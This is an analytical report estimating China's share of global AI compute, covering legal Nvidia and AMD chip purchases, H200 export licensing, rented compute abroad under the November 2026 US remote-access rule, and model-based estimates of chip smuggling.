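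In March 2025, the United States had 75% and China 15% of the AI supercomputer capacity listed in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Its researchers found large AI systems through company announcements, news reports and existing lists, and compared countries using 470 of them. They estimate that their list covers 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so one new system can noticeably change the split. China's share of the list rose from about 20% at the start of 2019 to about 40% at the start of 2022, then fell to 15%, but the researchers aren't sure that the peak was real.

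The 15% is also a share of 16-bit speed. The survey bases H100e on 8-bit speed where a chip has an 8-bit mode, and in that unit China has 110,000, the United States 850,000 and the European Union 50,000. China's share of those three is 11%, and its share of the world total would be a little lower. An H100 runs twice as fast in 8 bits as in 16, so a system with no 8-bit rating counts for half as many H100e as it would if both were compared at 16 bits. Some of the drop from 15% may come from missing information, because the researchers often knew a Chinese system's total speed but not which chips it used. Measured in H100e, which ChinaTalk and Epoch AI also use, the survey's figure is closer to their 9 or 10% for chips inside China than the headline 15% is.

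It's hard to tell whether the survey missed a larger share of compute in China than elsewhere. It covered 20% of the Chinese total estimated for 2024 by IDC, a market research firm, which is about the same as its coverage of the United States. But it included only about 2% of the Nvidia chips made for the Chinese market, and 3% of the recent Nvidia chips that ByteDance reportedly owned. Chinese owners have good reason to keep quiet, since announcements of new supercomputers have often led to American sanctions. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used a later version of the data, treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound.

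### The Chinese government's totals

China's National Data Administration gives a figure that looks much larger, 1.59 million petaflops (1,590 exaflops) of "intelligent computing power" at the end of 2025. This includes 42 clusters in the 10,000-chip class (Gao 2026, *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*, reporting for the state news agency Xinhua). An exaflop is a billion billion operations a second.

The official figure of 1,590 exaflops is for 16-bit operations, whereas the H100e is normally based on 8-bit ones. Dividing the figure by the H100's 8-bit speed gives 800,000 chips, but using its 16-bit speed is fairer and gives 1.6 million. That is not far below the 1.8 million in Zakaria's count for chips inside China.

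The match may well be a coincidence. A single total for rated speed doesn't separate H20s from Ascends or from older and smaller chips, and data centres probably don't report smuggled chips to the government. The total also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and includes many that are little used. *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), from the Chinese state research institute CAICT, notes that use varies widely between AI computing centres and singles out those built by local governments and state-owned companies. This fits Corvino's assumption that much of the fleet is idle, but it doesn't support any particular percentage.

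The growth of the official total is another reason for caution. It was 788 exaflops at the end of June 2025, according to Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025), so it doubled in the following six months. The increase of about 800 exaflops equals about 810,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. For the whole of 2025, Zakaria's median for smuggled chips is 312,000 H100e, and You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, estimate Huawei's output at 530,000. China would therefore have had to install almost a full year's supply from its two main sources in half a year, when legal imports had nearly stopped.

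Companies may have been installing H20s that they bought earlier, but it seems at least as likely that officials changed what they count. IDC's 2024 total of 725 exaflops was in line with the government's numbers at the time. The journalist Gu Yekai reported that IDC had forecast only 1,037 exaflops for 2025. The official total had reached 1,882 exaflops by the end of March 2026, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026).

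### Compared with single American companies

OpenAI alone used about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That is roughly as much as all the chips inside China, and about 60% of what Chinese companies had, including rented chips. Google DeepMind used about 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million. China's total is split among ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek, state laboratories and many smaller firms.

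The gap may be even wider in research. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about equally between research and serving users, which suggests it had around 870,000 H100e for research by the end of the year. Corvino estimates that all of China's dedicated training clusters total 128,000 H100e. That is probably too low, because Corvino based it mainly on the cost of training finished models, and Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments. But even three times Corvino's estimate would be less than half of OpenAI's research compute.

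## Foreign chips obtained legally: purchases and rented computing

Legal purchases and rented chips together make up just over half of the 2.8 million H100e in ChinaTalk's count. Chinese companies bought nearly all of the purchased chips before April 2025 and have imported few since. Rented computing outside China has become their largest single source of compute, and US rules hardly restricted it until November 2026.

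### Purchases up to April 2025

Each round of US rules changed which chips Nvidia and AMD could sell, so ChinaTalk's count of legal purchases falls into three periods.

| Period | Chip | Number | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to October 2022 | Nvidia A100 | 197,789 | 62,363 |
| | AMD MI250X | 3,000 | 582 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | Nvidia A800 | 121,077 | 38,175 |
| | Nvidia H800 | 116,423 | 116,423 |
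| Late 2023 to April 2025 | Nvidia H20 | 1,495,352 | 223,658 |
| | AMD MI308X | 32,500 | 21,523 |
| Total | | about 1.97 million | about 463,000 |

The counts are less exact than they look, because they come from a model of Nvidia's and AMD's sales. The A100 figure is the least certain, because Nvidia sold that chip worldwide and the share that went to China has to be guessed. Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 for the Chinese market, so its sales of those chips are a much better guide to Chinese purchases. Other foreign suppliers add very little. Google and Amazon mostly keep their chips in their own data centres, and Intel's Gaudi chips sold badly everywhere and have no confirmed Chinese buyers.

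H20s make up three-quarters of the chips in the table but slightly less than half of the compute. H800s make up 6% of the chips but a quarter of the compute, and Chinese companies bought all of them in the year before the October 2023 rule restricted their sale.

That rule did not reduce how much compute China bought legally each year. China bought about 155,000 H100e in the year when it could buy the A800 and H800, and about 245,000 in the roughly eighteen months when it could buy the H20, or about 160,000 a year. But world sales were growing about 2.5-fold a year by then, so China's share of them shrank rapidly.

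China's H20 purchases look much larger when measured by memory bandwidth than by arithmetic. An H20 can fetch 4 terabytes of data a second, compared with 3.35 for an H100, so 1.5 million H20s have as much bandwidth as about 1.8 million H100s. Bandwidth often matters more than arithmetic for serving a finished model to users, and for that use the H20s were by far the largest legal purchase China has made.

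The figure for AMD's MI308X, 0.66 H100e per chip, is probably too high. ChinaTalk describes the MI308X as AMD's equivalent of the H20, which is rated at 0.15. The October 2023 rule also stopped sales of the A800, which is rated at 0.32, so a chip twice as fast is very unlikely to have stayed on sale. Counting the MI308X at the H20's rate would lower the total by about 17,000 H100e, or less than 4%.

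### The H20 ban and Beijing's response

In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell H20s to China. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion for chips and parts that it could not sell elsewhere. In July, Nvidia said officials had assured it that they would grant licences, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from H20 and MI308X sales in China.

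By then, Beijing had turned against the H20. At the end of July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, but Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying them. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s. At an assumed $12,000 each, that is around 4,000 chips, or about 600 H100e.

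### Two permissions for the H200

The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so it counts as one H100e, nearly seven times as much as an H20. It also has more and faster memory than the H100. US rules had barred its sale to China, but in December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers. The decision followed a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

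The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into effect on January 13, 2026, saying it would review applications to export the H200 and comparable chips case by case. According to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026), exporters must give assurances about US supply and security, have a third party test the chips, and guard against remote access by prohibited users.

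The US government also collects a 25% import tariff on each H200, which would be $6,750 on a chip valued at $27,000. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and they enter the United States before going on to China. They probably take this route because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports but allows taxes on imports.

Even when the United States licenses Nvidia to export a chip to China, importers need separate permission from Beijing. For most of 2026, Beijing was the stricter of the two governments.

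In November 2025, BIS also suspended a broader rule for one year. The rule, introduced that September, applied BIS's restrictions on listed companies to firms that those companies own by half or more, which would have stopped a listed company from buying through an unlisted subsidiary. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extends the suspension to January 10, 2027. The suspension makes little difference for advanced AI chips, because any buyer in China needs a licence for them anyway. It matters more for less advanced goods, which an unlisted subsidiary can often buy without one.

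### Licences, warehouses and deliveries in 2026

By May 11, the US government had reportedly licensed the sale of 879,868 chips. Reuters reported that month that ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, had approval to buy H200s. If all the licensed chips were H200s and had arrived, they would have added almost twice as much compute as all of China's earlier legal purchases.

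Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, told Congress on July 14, 2026, that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. The next day, Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, reported that American officials were still adding to the list of licensed buyers.

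Also in July, the technology publication The Information reported that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. The total might be under 200,000, and Beijing wanted the companies to prioritise Chinese processors for inference. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), another Reuters story, relays this account and notes that Chinese chips do not yet match some of the capabilities that make the H200 useful for training. Beijing therefore seems to have been willing to allow foreign chips mainly for work where domestic ones were weakest.

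The first substantial deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Their American licences allowed far more, apparently up to 100,000 chips per company, but *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that most of each allowance had to stay outside the mainland. In practice this meant Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

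By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, two people told Reuters. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and intermediaries had brought in small additional quantities by indirect routes. An H200 counts as one H100e, so the figures below also give compute in H100e.

| Stage | H200s |
|---|---|
| Chips licensed by the US by May 11 | 879,868 (if all were H200s) |
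| Possible total of Beijing's approvals, as reported in July | under 200,000 |
| In Hong Kong in early November | about 600,000 |
| Sold by Nvidia in the quarter to October 25 | about 89,000 (at $27,000 each) |
| Received by each of several large companies | about 10,000 |

Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on November 17 that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China in the quarter. Nvidia did not say how many chips it sold, and it does not publish their price. An eight-chip server cost roughly 2 million yuan in mainland China in late 2025, or about $37,000 per chip, but that includes the rest of the server and the dealer's margin, so Nvidia presumably charged less. At $27,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 H200s. It would buy 120,000 at $20,000 a chip and about 65,000 at $37,000.

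These sales are hard to reconcile with the stockpile in Hong Kong. At $27,000 each, 600,000 chips would cost about $16 billion. The $2.4 billion would cover them all only if Nvidia had sold H200s for $4,000 each. Kessler's testimony also makes large shipments before mid-July unlikely.

One possible explanation is that Nvidia has booked as sales only the chips that Beijing let in. Nine companies with 10,000 each would have 90,000, very close to the estimate from revenue. The rest could be in Hong Kong, with Nvidia yet to complete the sale. If six or seven buyers each had to leave about 90,000 chips outside the mainland, that would account for some 600,000, so this number is plausible too. But it comes from two anonymous people and may be wrong.

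These chips should not yet count as compute that China can use, whoever owns them. Running 600,000 H200s would take at least 660 megawatts, even at the 1.1 kilowatts per H100e that OpenAI's data centres need. Most of the chips will stay in storage until Hong Kong can supply that much power or they move to the mainland. US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, so chips there have already passed the American checks and mainly need Beijing's permission to move.

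Prices suggest that Chinese companies want H200 chips. By the end of October, a dealer in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip H200 server, about three times the price a year earlier. That was an offer, not a confirmed sale, and a public tender gives a somewhat firmer price. On October 21, Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, or about $65,000, more than double the assumed Nvidia price. The low imports are therefore probably due more to Beijing's limits than to weak demand.

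In the same November earnings call, Kress said that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. A new committee to oversee compliance with national security and export rules was announced the same day, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA больше не будет продавать Китаю ускорители H200* (2026). Shipments had apparently not resumed by early December.

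A footnote in AI 2027 has China legally importing about 1 million chips (250,000 H100e) between mid-2025 and mid-2026. The actual figure was close to zero, because the H20 trade had collapsed and the H200s had not yet arrived. Removing these imports from the footnote would lower China's mid-2026 stock from 3 million to 2.75 million H100e, and its share of Dean's world total by about one percentage point. AI 2027 predicted that the US government would limit legal imports, but did not consider that the Chinese government might refuse them.

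### The RTX PRO 5500

Chinese companies have placed large orders for the RTX PRO 5500, a weaker Nvidia product that US rules allow them to buy. It is a graphics card for professional workstations, and they plan to use it mainly for inference. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million cards, worth over $35 billion at list price, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти замовили чипів Nvidia на понад $35 млрд* (2026), also drawing on Reuters, reports that orders from all Chinese customers exceed 6 million cards at about $11,400 each.

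Nvidia cannot make nearly that many. It expects to produce at most 3 million cards for the whole world in 2027, because it is reserving most of its capacity at TSMC for Rubin, its next generation of data-centre chips. One source told Reuters that Nvidia's partners might get only 5 to 10% of what they asked for. That would be 300,000 to 600,000 cards if it applied to all the Chinese orders. Commercial deliveries should start in the first quarter of 2027, and Chinese companies expect only tens of thousands of cards by early that year, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026).

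The orders are therefore better evidence of demand than of supply. To be exempt from the licence requirement, the card has to be slower than an A800, so it can be equivalent to at most about 0.3 H100e. Even 600,000 cards would add at most about 180,000 H100e, none of which belongs in a count for 2026. The companies may also have ordered more than they need, since customers who expect to receive a tenth of an order have a reason to inflate it.

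### Why Chinese companies rent chips abroad

Since October 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company anywhere in the world, even for its own data centre in Malaysia. But the company could rent computing on the same chips from an American or Singaporean firm that owned them.

Renting computing remotely was generally lawful because of how BIS interpreted the word "export". In January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to its export rules, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014. The controls applied to goods, software and technology that passed to a foreign customer, and someone who only sends data to a remote server and gets back the result receives none of these. The law firm Wiley describes this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026),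 and adds that BIS treated software in much the same way. A foreigner could use a program on an American server as long as they could not download it or receive its code.

Renting also gives Chinese companies newer chips than they can legally buy. Many of the Southeast Asian data centres have Nvidia's latest models, which Nvidia can service, unlike smuggled chips. Supplying all of the rented compute in ChinaTalk's estimate would take about 410,000 B200s, roughly a quarter of the number of H20s that China bought.

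### How much they rent

To reach its estimate of 1,026,000 H100e, ChinaTalk started with known projects. The largest and most uncertain is a cluster in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, that serves ByteDance and involves the American cloud company Oracle. Tencent and Alibaba have projects elsewhere in Southeast Asia. Chip counts are confirmed for some smaller customers, such as the Chinese AI company INF Tech. ChinaTalk then added ranges for data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, based on tender documents and press reports, and multiplied the result by a factor to account for undiscovered rentals.

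That last factor, the multiplier, makes the result especially fragile because there is no direct evidence for its size and an error in it changes the whole total, rather than one data centre's contribution. The 90% range of 600,000 to 1.8 million H100e comes from the ranges ChinaTalk chose for its inputs, so it is too narrow if those are.

The four largest American cloud providers do not publish what percentage of their compute serves companies based in China, and none would tell ChinaTalk when it asked. Even less is known about "neoclouds", smaller firms that specialise in renting out AI chips. People in the industry told ChinaTalk that neoclouds get persistent requests from Chinese customers, but did not say how many neoclouds accept them.

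Dean's judgement that China has the use of half of the "rest of the world" chips allows a rough comparison with ChinaTalk's estimate. That half was 4.5% of the world total at the end of 2024, or about 380,000 H100e. The same share of the 20 million H100e in the world a year later would be 900,000. This is close to ChinaTalk's estimate, but it includes some smuggled chips and depends heavily on the assumption that China uses half. If Chinese companies used a quarter of those chips, the figure for the end of 2025 would be 450,000, below ChinaTalk's range. If they used three-quarters, it would be 1.35 million.

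Uncertainty about rented chips alone gives a range of 12% to 18% for China's share of the world's compute. The low end adds 600,000 rented H100e to the 1.8 million inside China, and the high end adds 1.8 million.

### What rented chips are good for

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use this pool for large-scale training, because of latency, the delay in sending data between China and the data centre. A commenter on its article replied that latency should not prevent training, and that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were probably the bigger obstacle.

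The commenter's argument is stronger where a single site is large enough for the whole training run. The chips in a cluster exchange results constantly, but that traffic stays inside the building. The developer sends the training data once and collects the finished model at the end, and a delay of a fraction of a second doesn't matter for either transfer. Latency would be a serious problem only for a run split across distant sites. A million H100e spread over dozens of sites and owners can therefore support many medium-sized training runs, but not a single run that needs all of them.

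Inference can tolerate some delay too. A signal takes a few hundredths of a second to travel from Beijing to Johor, while a chatbot usually takes several seconds to write its answer. Restrictions on Chinese users' data are likely to matter more than the delay. Those restrictions are not a problem when serving customers outside China, and ByteDance has many such customers through TikTok.

The main weakness of rented compute is that someone else controls it. The owner can let a contract lapse or sell the capacity to an American developer instead. The US government can also put pressure on the owner, who will want to keep buying Nvidia's chips. A Chinese company that has H20s in its own data centre faces neither risk.

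### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The US government used this leverage on November 16, 2026, when BIS announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the chip controls. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. The rule took effect three days later as an "interim final" rule, meaning BIS could put it into force before inviting comments. The comment period runs until January 19, 2027.

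The rule controls the chips that go into data centres but does not ban renting itself. A company now needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the details.

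"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million. An H100 scores about 15,832 on that measure, so the limit is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100e

or about 300 B200s. To rent a million H100e without exceeding it, Chinese companies would need more than 1,300 separate data centres. Operators cannot get around the limit by dividing a cluster on paper, because the rule adds together data centres that share resources and workloads over a network.

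The limit would still allow a Chinese start-up to train a model on the scale of DeepSeek's V3. A cluster of 758 H800s could supply the 2.788 million chip-hours DeepSeek reported for that model in about five months. But the rule would keep a large developer from renting a cluster of tens of thousands of chips.

Two other provisions make the control harder to avoid. It still applies after the chips are first sold, so a data centre that starts out with European customers needs a licence if it later switches its chips to serving Chinese customers above the limit. It also covers American chips built into a foreign-made server, even if they make up only a small part of the server's value.

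BIS also began to require licences for most sales of advanced chips to five more countries: Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had determined that chips sent there carry a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Buyers with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. An American cloud company can therefore still equip a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, without this licence, but it needs a separate licence to rent ByteDance more than the permitted amount of computing.

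The same rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the government had not enforced since May 2025. It also gave foundries fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer falls outside the controls.

### What happens to existing rentals

The near-term effect on China's compute depends on what happens to the roughly one million H100e that Chinese companies already rent. Data centres that were providing more than the limit before the rule came out have 90 days, until about February 17, 2027, to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers the scope of this provision unclear. On a plain reading, a data centre without a licence could lose access to new chips but would not have to shut down the ones it has. An operator that planned to expand would have a strong reason to drop its Chinese customers, but one that already had all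 the chips it wanted might keep serving them.

If every operator gave up its Chinese customers, China's share of world compute would fall from 14% to 9%, by ChinaTalk's count. That is unlikely to happen all at once, because BIS may grant some licences and the rule exempts commercial recommenders, the systems that choose which videos or products to show someone. The breadth of that exemption matters a great deal to ByteDance, whose main business depends on recommending videos. Data centres may struggle to check whether a customer running a recommender is also using the chips to train a language model.

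Enforcement also depends on what suppliers know, because the licence requirement applies when a supplier has "knowledge" of the Chinese use. The rule requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign foundries to investigate their customers, including indirect Chinese ownership. The Biden administration had proposed a "know your customer" regulation for cloud companies in January 2024, and ChinaTalk argued that the government needed a similar rule even to measure Chinese use. The new duty to investigate customers could improve future estimates if operators report what they find.

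The rule may also face a legal challenge because it makes claims about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable", because BIS had said since 2009 that remote computing was outside its rules. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS explicit authority over remote access. BIS could then control the rental of chips already in place, whereas the November rule applies only when someone ships or transfers a chip.

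## Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100e of AI chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about a third of the compute inside China and 3% of the world's, and roughly equals the compute that the American developer xAI had at the time.

In ChinaTalk's count, legal purchases and Chinese-designed chips add up to about 1.36 million H100e. Adding Epoch AI's low figure for smuggling gives China 8% of the world's compute, and adding the high figure gives it 15%, excluding rented chips. At the high end, smugglers would have supplied more than half of the compute in the country.

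Smuggling on this scale is fairly new. In late 2023, analysts at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, thought the volume was still low. The tighter export rule of October 2023 and the H20 ban of April 2025 then gave Chinese companies more reason to pay smugglers.

Epoch AI estimated smuggling in two ways. One starts with chips that leave legitimate suppliers outside China, and the other starts with dealers who sell banned chips inside China. Nearly every smuggled chip has to pass through both stages, so the two totals should be roughly the same.

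### The known cases

For the first route, Epoch AI used indictments and press investigations to list 12 alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, excluding attempts known to have failed. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases, Supermicro (about 141,000 H100e) and Megaspeed (about 111,000), account for nearly 90% of the compute.

In the Supermicro case, US prosecutors have charged three people, Liaw, Chang and Sun, with conspiring to ship AI servers worth $2.5 billion to Chinese customers in 2024 and 2025. According to FDD (2026), another Washington think tank, all three had ties to Super Micro Computer, a large American server maker that Liaw co-founded, though the indictment does not name the company. Prosecutors allege that the servers went to a front company that could not have stored or used so many, and that most of them went on to China through brokers.

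It is less clear how much of the $2.5 billion reached China. The only explicit claim Epoch AI finds in the indictment is for $510 million of servers in April and May 2025, while FDD gives $150 million for the same two months. Epoch AI therefore uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion in its model. All of these figures rest on accusations that a court may not accept.

The evidence on Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, is weaker. Bloomberg reported that the company imported hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, containing at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia listed the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000 chips. Epoch AI bases its estimate on the difference of 50,000 chips, mostly recent Blackwells, and its model allows for anywhere from none to all of them having reached China.

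The missing chips could be in a warehouse or in a data centre that Nvidia did not visit. Megaspeed also rents chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies (Grunewald, 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). If the 50,000 chips were in an unlisted data centre in South-East Asia with Chinese customers, they would count as rented rather than smuggled.

The US Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to a joint statement with the Department of Justice (2026). In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean police inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The statement, dated November 17, 2026, announced no charges against Megaspeed,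 which denies wrongdoing.

The two departments issued the statement partly to correct what they called inaccurate reporting. A week earlier, *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) had relayed a New York Times report that the inquiry stalled after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. Grunewald describes the contact more mildly, saying the lawyer asked Commerce officials what was going on after Singapore detained a Megaspeed executive.

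The only figure that Epoch AI traces to a plea deal is 1,776 H100s, less than 1% of the 282,000 H100e total. It comes from a case involving a company called Hao Global.

### Allowing for undetected smuggling

Epoch AI adjusts the list of cases in two opposite directions. It reduces the total, because some allegations may be false or exaggerated and some chips may never have arrived. It then scales the result up for smuggling that nobody has reported:

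smuggled compute ≈ (alleged compute × share that reached China × accuracy of the reports) ÷ share of smuggling detected

A rough calculation uses the middle of each range. Three-quarters of the Supermicro chips is 106,000 H100e, half of the Megaspeed chips is 55,000, and the other ten cases add about 30,000, for a total of 191,000. Epoch AI's median estimate for the accuracy of reports is 80%, which lowers the total to 153,000. The final estimate then depends on the detection rate.

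| Share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled (H100e) | Undetected part (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 | 1,377,000 |
| 25% | 612,000 | 459,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 | 38,000 |

The results are close to those of Epoch AI's full simulation. Its median for this route is 530,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of that range comes from the detection rate, for which Epoch AI uses a median of 25% and a range of 10 to 80%. (A note to the same report gives the upper end as 60%, which would raise the lowest total in the table to about 255,000.)

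The 25% comes partly from studies of other crimes, which found that investigators detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. Epoch AI expects chip smuggling to be easier to detect than drug smuggling, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can often reconstruct earlier shipments from the paperwork. These are reasonable comparisons, but none of them measures chip smuggling.

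At 25%, the undetected trade is more than three times the size of everything alleged in the Supermicro case. Investigators may already be looking into some of it without having said so publicly. The Commerce Department put a hold on shipments to Supermicro's alleged front company long before the indictment became public.

Using one detection rate for every case may also make the total too high. Large schemes are harder to hide than small ones and make up nearly all of the known compute. If investigators had found 80% of the compute in large schemes but only 10% in small ones, the rough calculation would give about 400,000 H100e instead of 612,000.

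### Counting dealers in China

The second route is to estimate the size of the market in China by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. Selling the chips is legal in China, so many dealers advertise and reporters can talk to them. In July 2024, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors online and contacted 25 of them. A month later, the New York Times found nearly 100 shops offering banned chips and spoke to 11. Many dealers said they had only dozens of chips at a time, but one mentioned orders for 200 or 300, and another mentioned a single order for 2,000.

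Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 dealers were active in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, when reporters gave fewer counts. It assumes each dealer sells 204 to 12,000 chips a year, but raises the upper limit to an annual rate of 40,000 for April to July 2025, when the H20 ban pushed up demand. The Financial Times had reported that one reseller, Gate of the Era, handled almost $400 million of chips in that period, in a total market of more than $1 billion.

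For example, 75 dealers selling 1,600 chips each would have sold 120,000 chips in 2024. Epoch AI also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips go through such dealers, because some companies arrange their own imports. The total would then be 120,000 ÷ 0.82, or about 146,000 chips.

Multiplying the number of dealers by their average sales gives anywhere from fewer than 8,000 chips sold in 2024, if both are at the bottom of their ranges, to 1.8 million, if both are at the top. The model narrows this range by letting sales vary from dealer to dealer, so that large and small dealers offset each other. For 2024 and 2025 together, this method gives a median of 700,000 H100e and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

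### Combining the two routes

Epoch AI takes a random result from each route and averages them, giving more weight to the first because it uses specific quantities from indictments. Repeating this many times gives the final median of about 660,000 H100e.

This is higher than a weighted average of the two medians, which would be below 615,000 because more than half the weight is on 530,000. The difference comes from the long upper tail of both distributions. Suppose each route were equally likely to give 200,000, 500,000 or 1.6 million. Both medians would be 500,000, but if you averaged each of the nine possible pairs, the median of those averages would be 900,000.

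Epoch AI acknowledges that averaging the two routes raises the median and narrows the range. Because both routes estimate the same quantity, it could instead have used the result from one or the other each time, which would have put the median nearer 600,000 and widened the range. The difference of about 50,000 in the median is small compared with the other uncertainties, but it comes from how Epoch AI combined the results, not from evidence of smuggling.

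The two estimates agree fairly well but are not fully independent. Supermicro servers were popular with the dealers the Financial Times investigated, so some of the chips on sale may also appear in the indictment. Their agreement also doesn't establish the detection rate, because a median of 700,000 with a tenfold range is compatible with rates from under 10% to well over 50%.

### Differences between the estimates

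Two earlier estimates cover parts of the same period. The CNAS working paper *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* is the source of Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist's estimate for 2024. Epoch AI adapted their model for its count of dealers. ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for 2024 and ran its own simulation for 2025.

| | CNAS (2024) and ChinaTalk (2025) | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
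| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| H100e, 2025 | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1,289,000) |
| H100e, both years | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

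The figures in the first column are inconsistent because ChinaTalk counted each of the roughly 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 as one H100e. In the CNAS model, about a third of those chips were A100s, which are equivalent to 0.32 H100e each. With that mix, ChinaTalk's total for both years would fall from 452,000 to 415,000.

For 2024, Epoch AI estimates more chips than ChinaTalk and better ones, with H100s and H200s making up 83% of the total, compared with 67% in ChinaTalk's estimate. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips were Blackwells, while ChinaTalk's figures imply a larger share of H100s. The average chip that year is worth 1.71 H100e in Epoch AI's estimate and 1.44 in ChinaTalk's. About 92,000 of the 168,000 H100e gap comes from Epoch AI counting more chips, and 76,000 comes from it assuming newer models.

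The evidence favours Epoch AI on the second point. The Financial Times found that the B200 was the most sought-after and most widely available smuggled chip during the H20 ban, and most of Megaspeed's missing chips seem to be Blackwells. The number of smuggled chips is harder to judge. ChinaTalk's 2025 median was only 240,000 H100e until the Supermicro charges became public, so another large indictment could easily push both estimates up again.

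Epoch AI's 480,000 H100e for 2025 is also close to the 450,000 that AI 2027 has smugglers bringing in between mid-2025 and mid-2026.

### Malaysian and Chinese trade records

Customs data can be used to check smuggling estimates without guessing a detection rate. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Importing the chips does not break Chinese law, so a smuggler has more reason to mislead Malaysian customs than Chinese customs.

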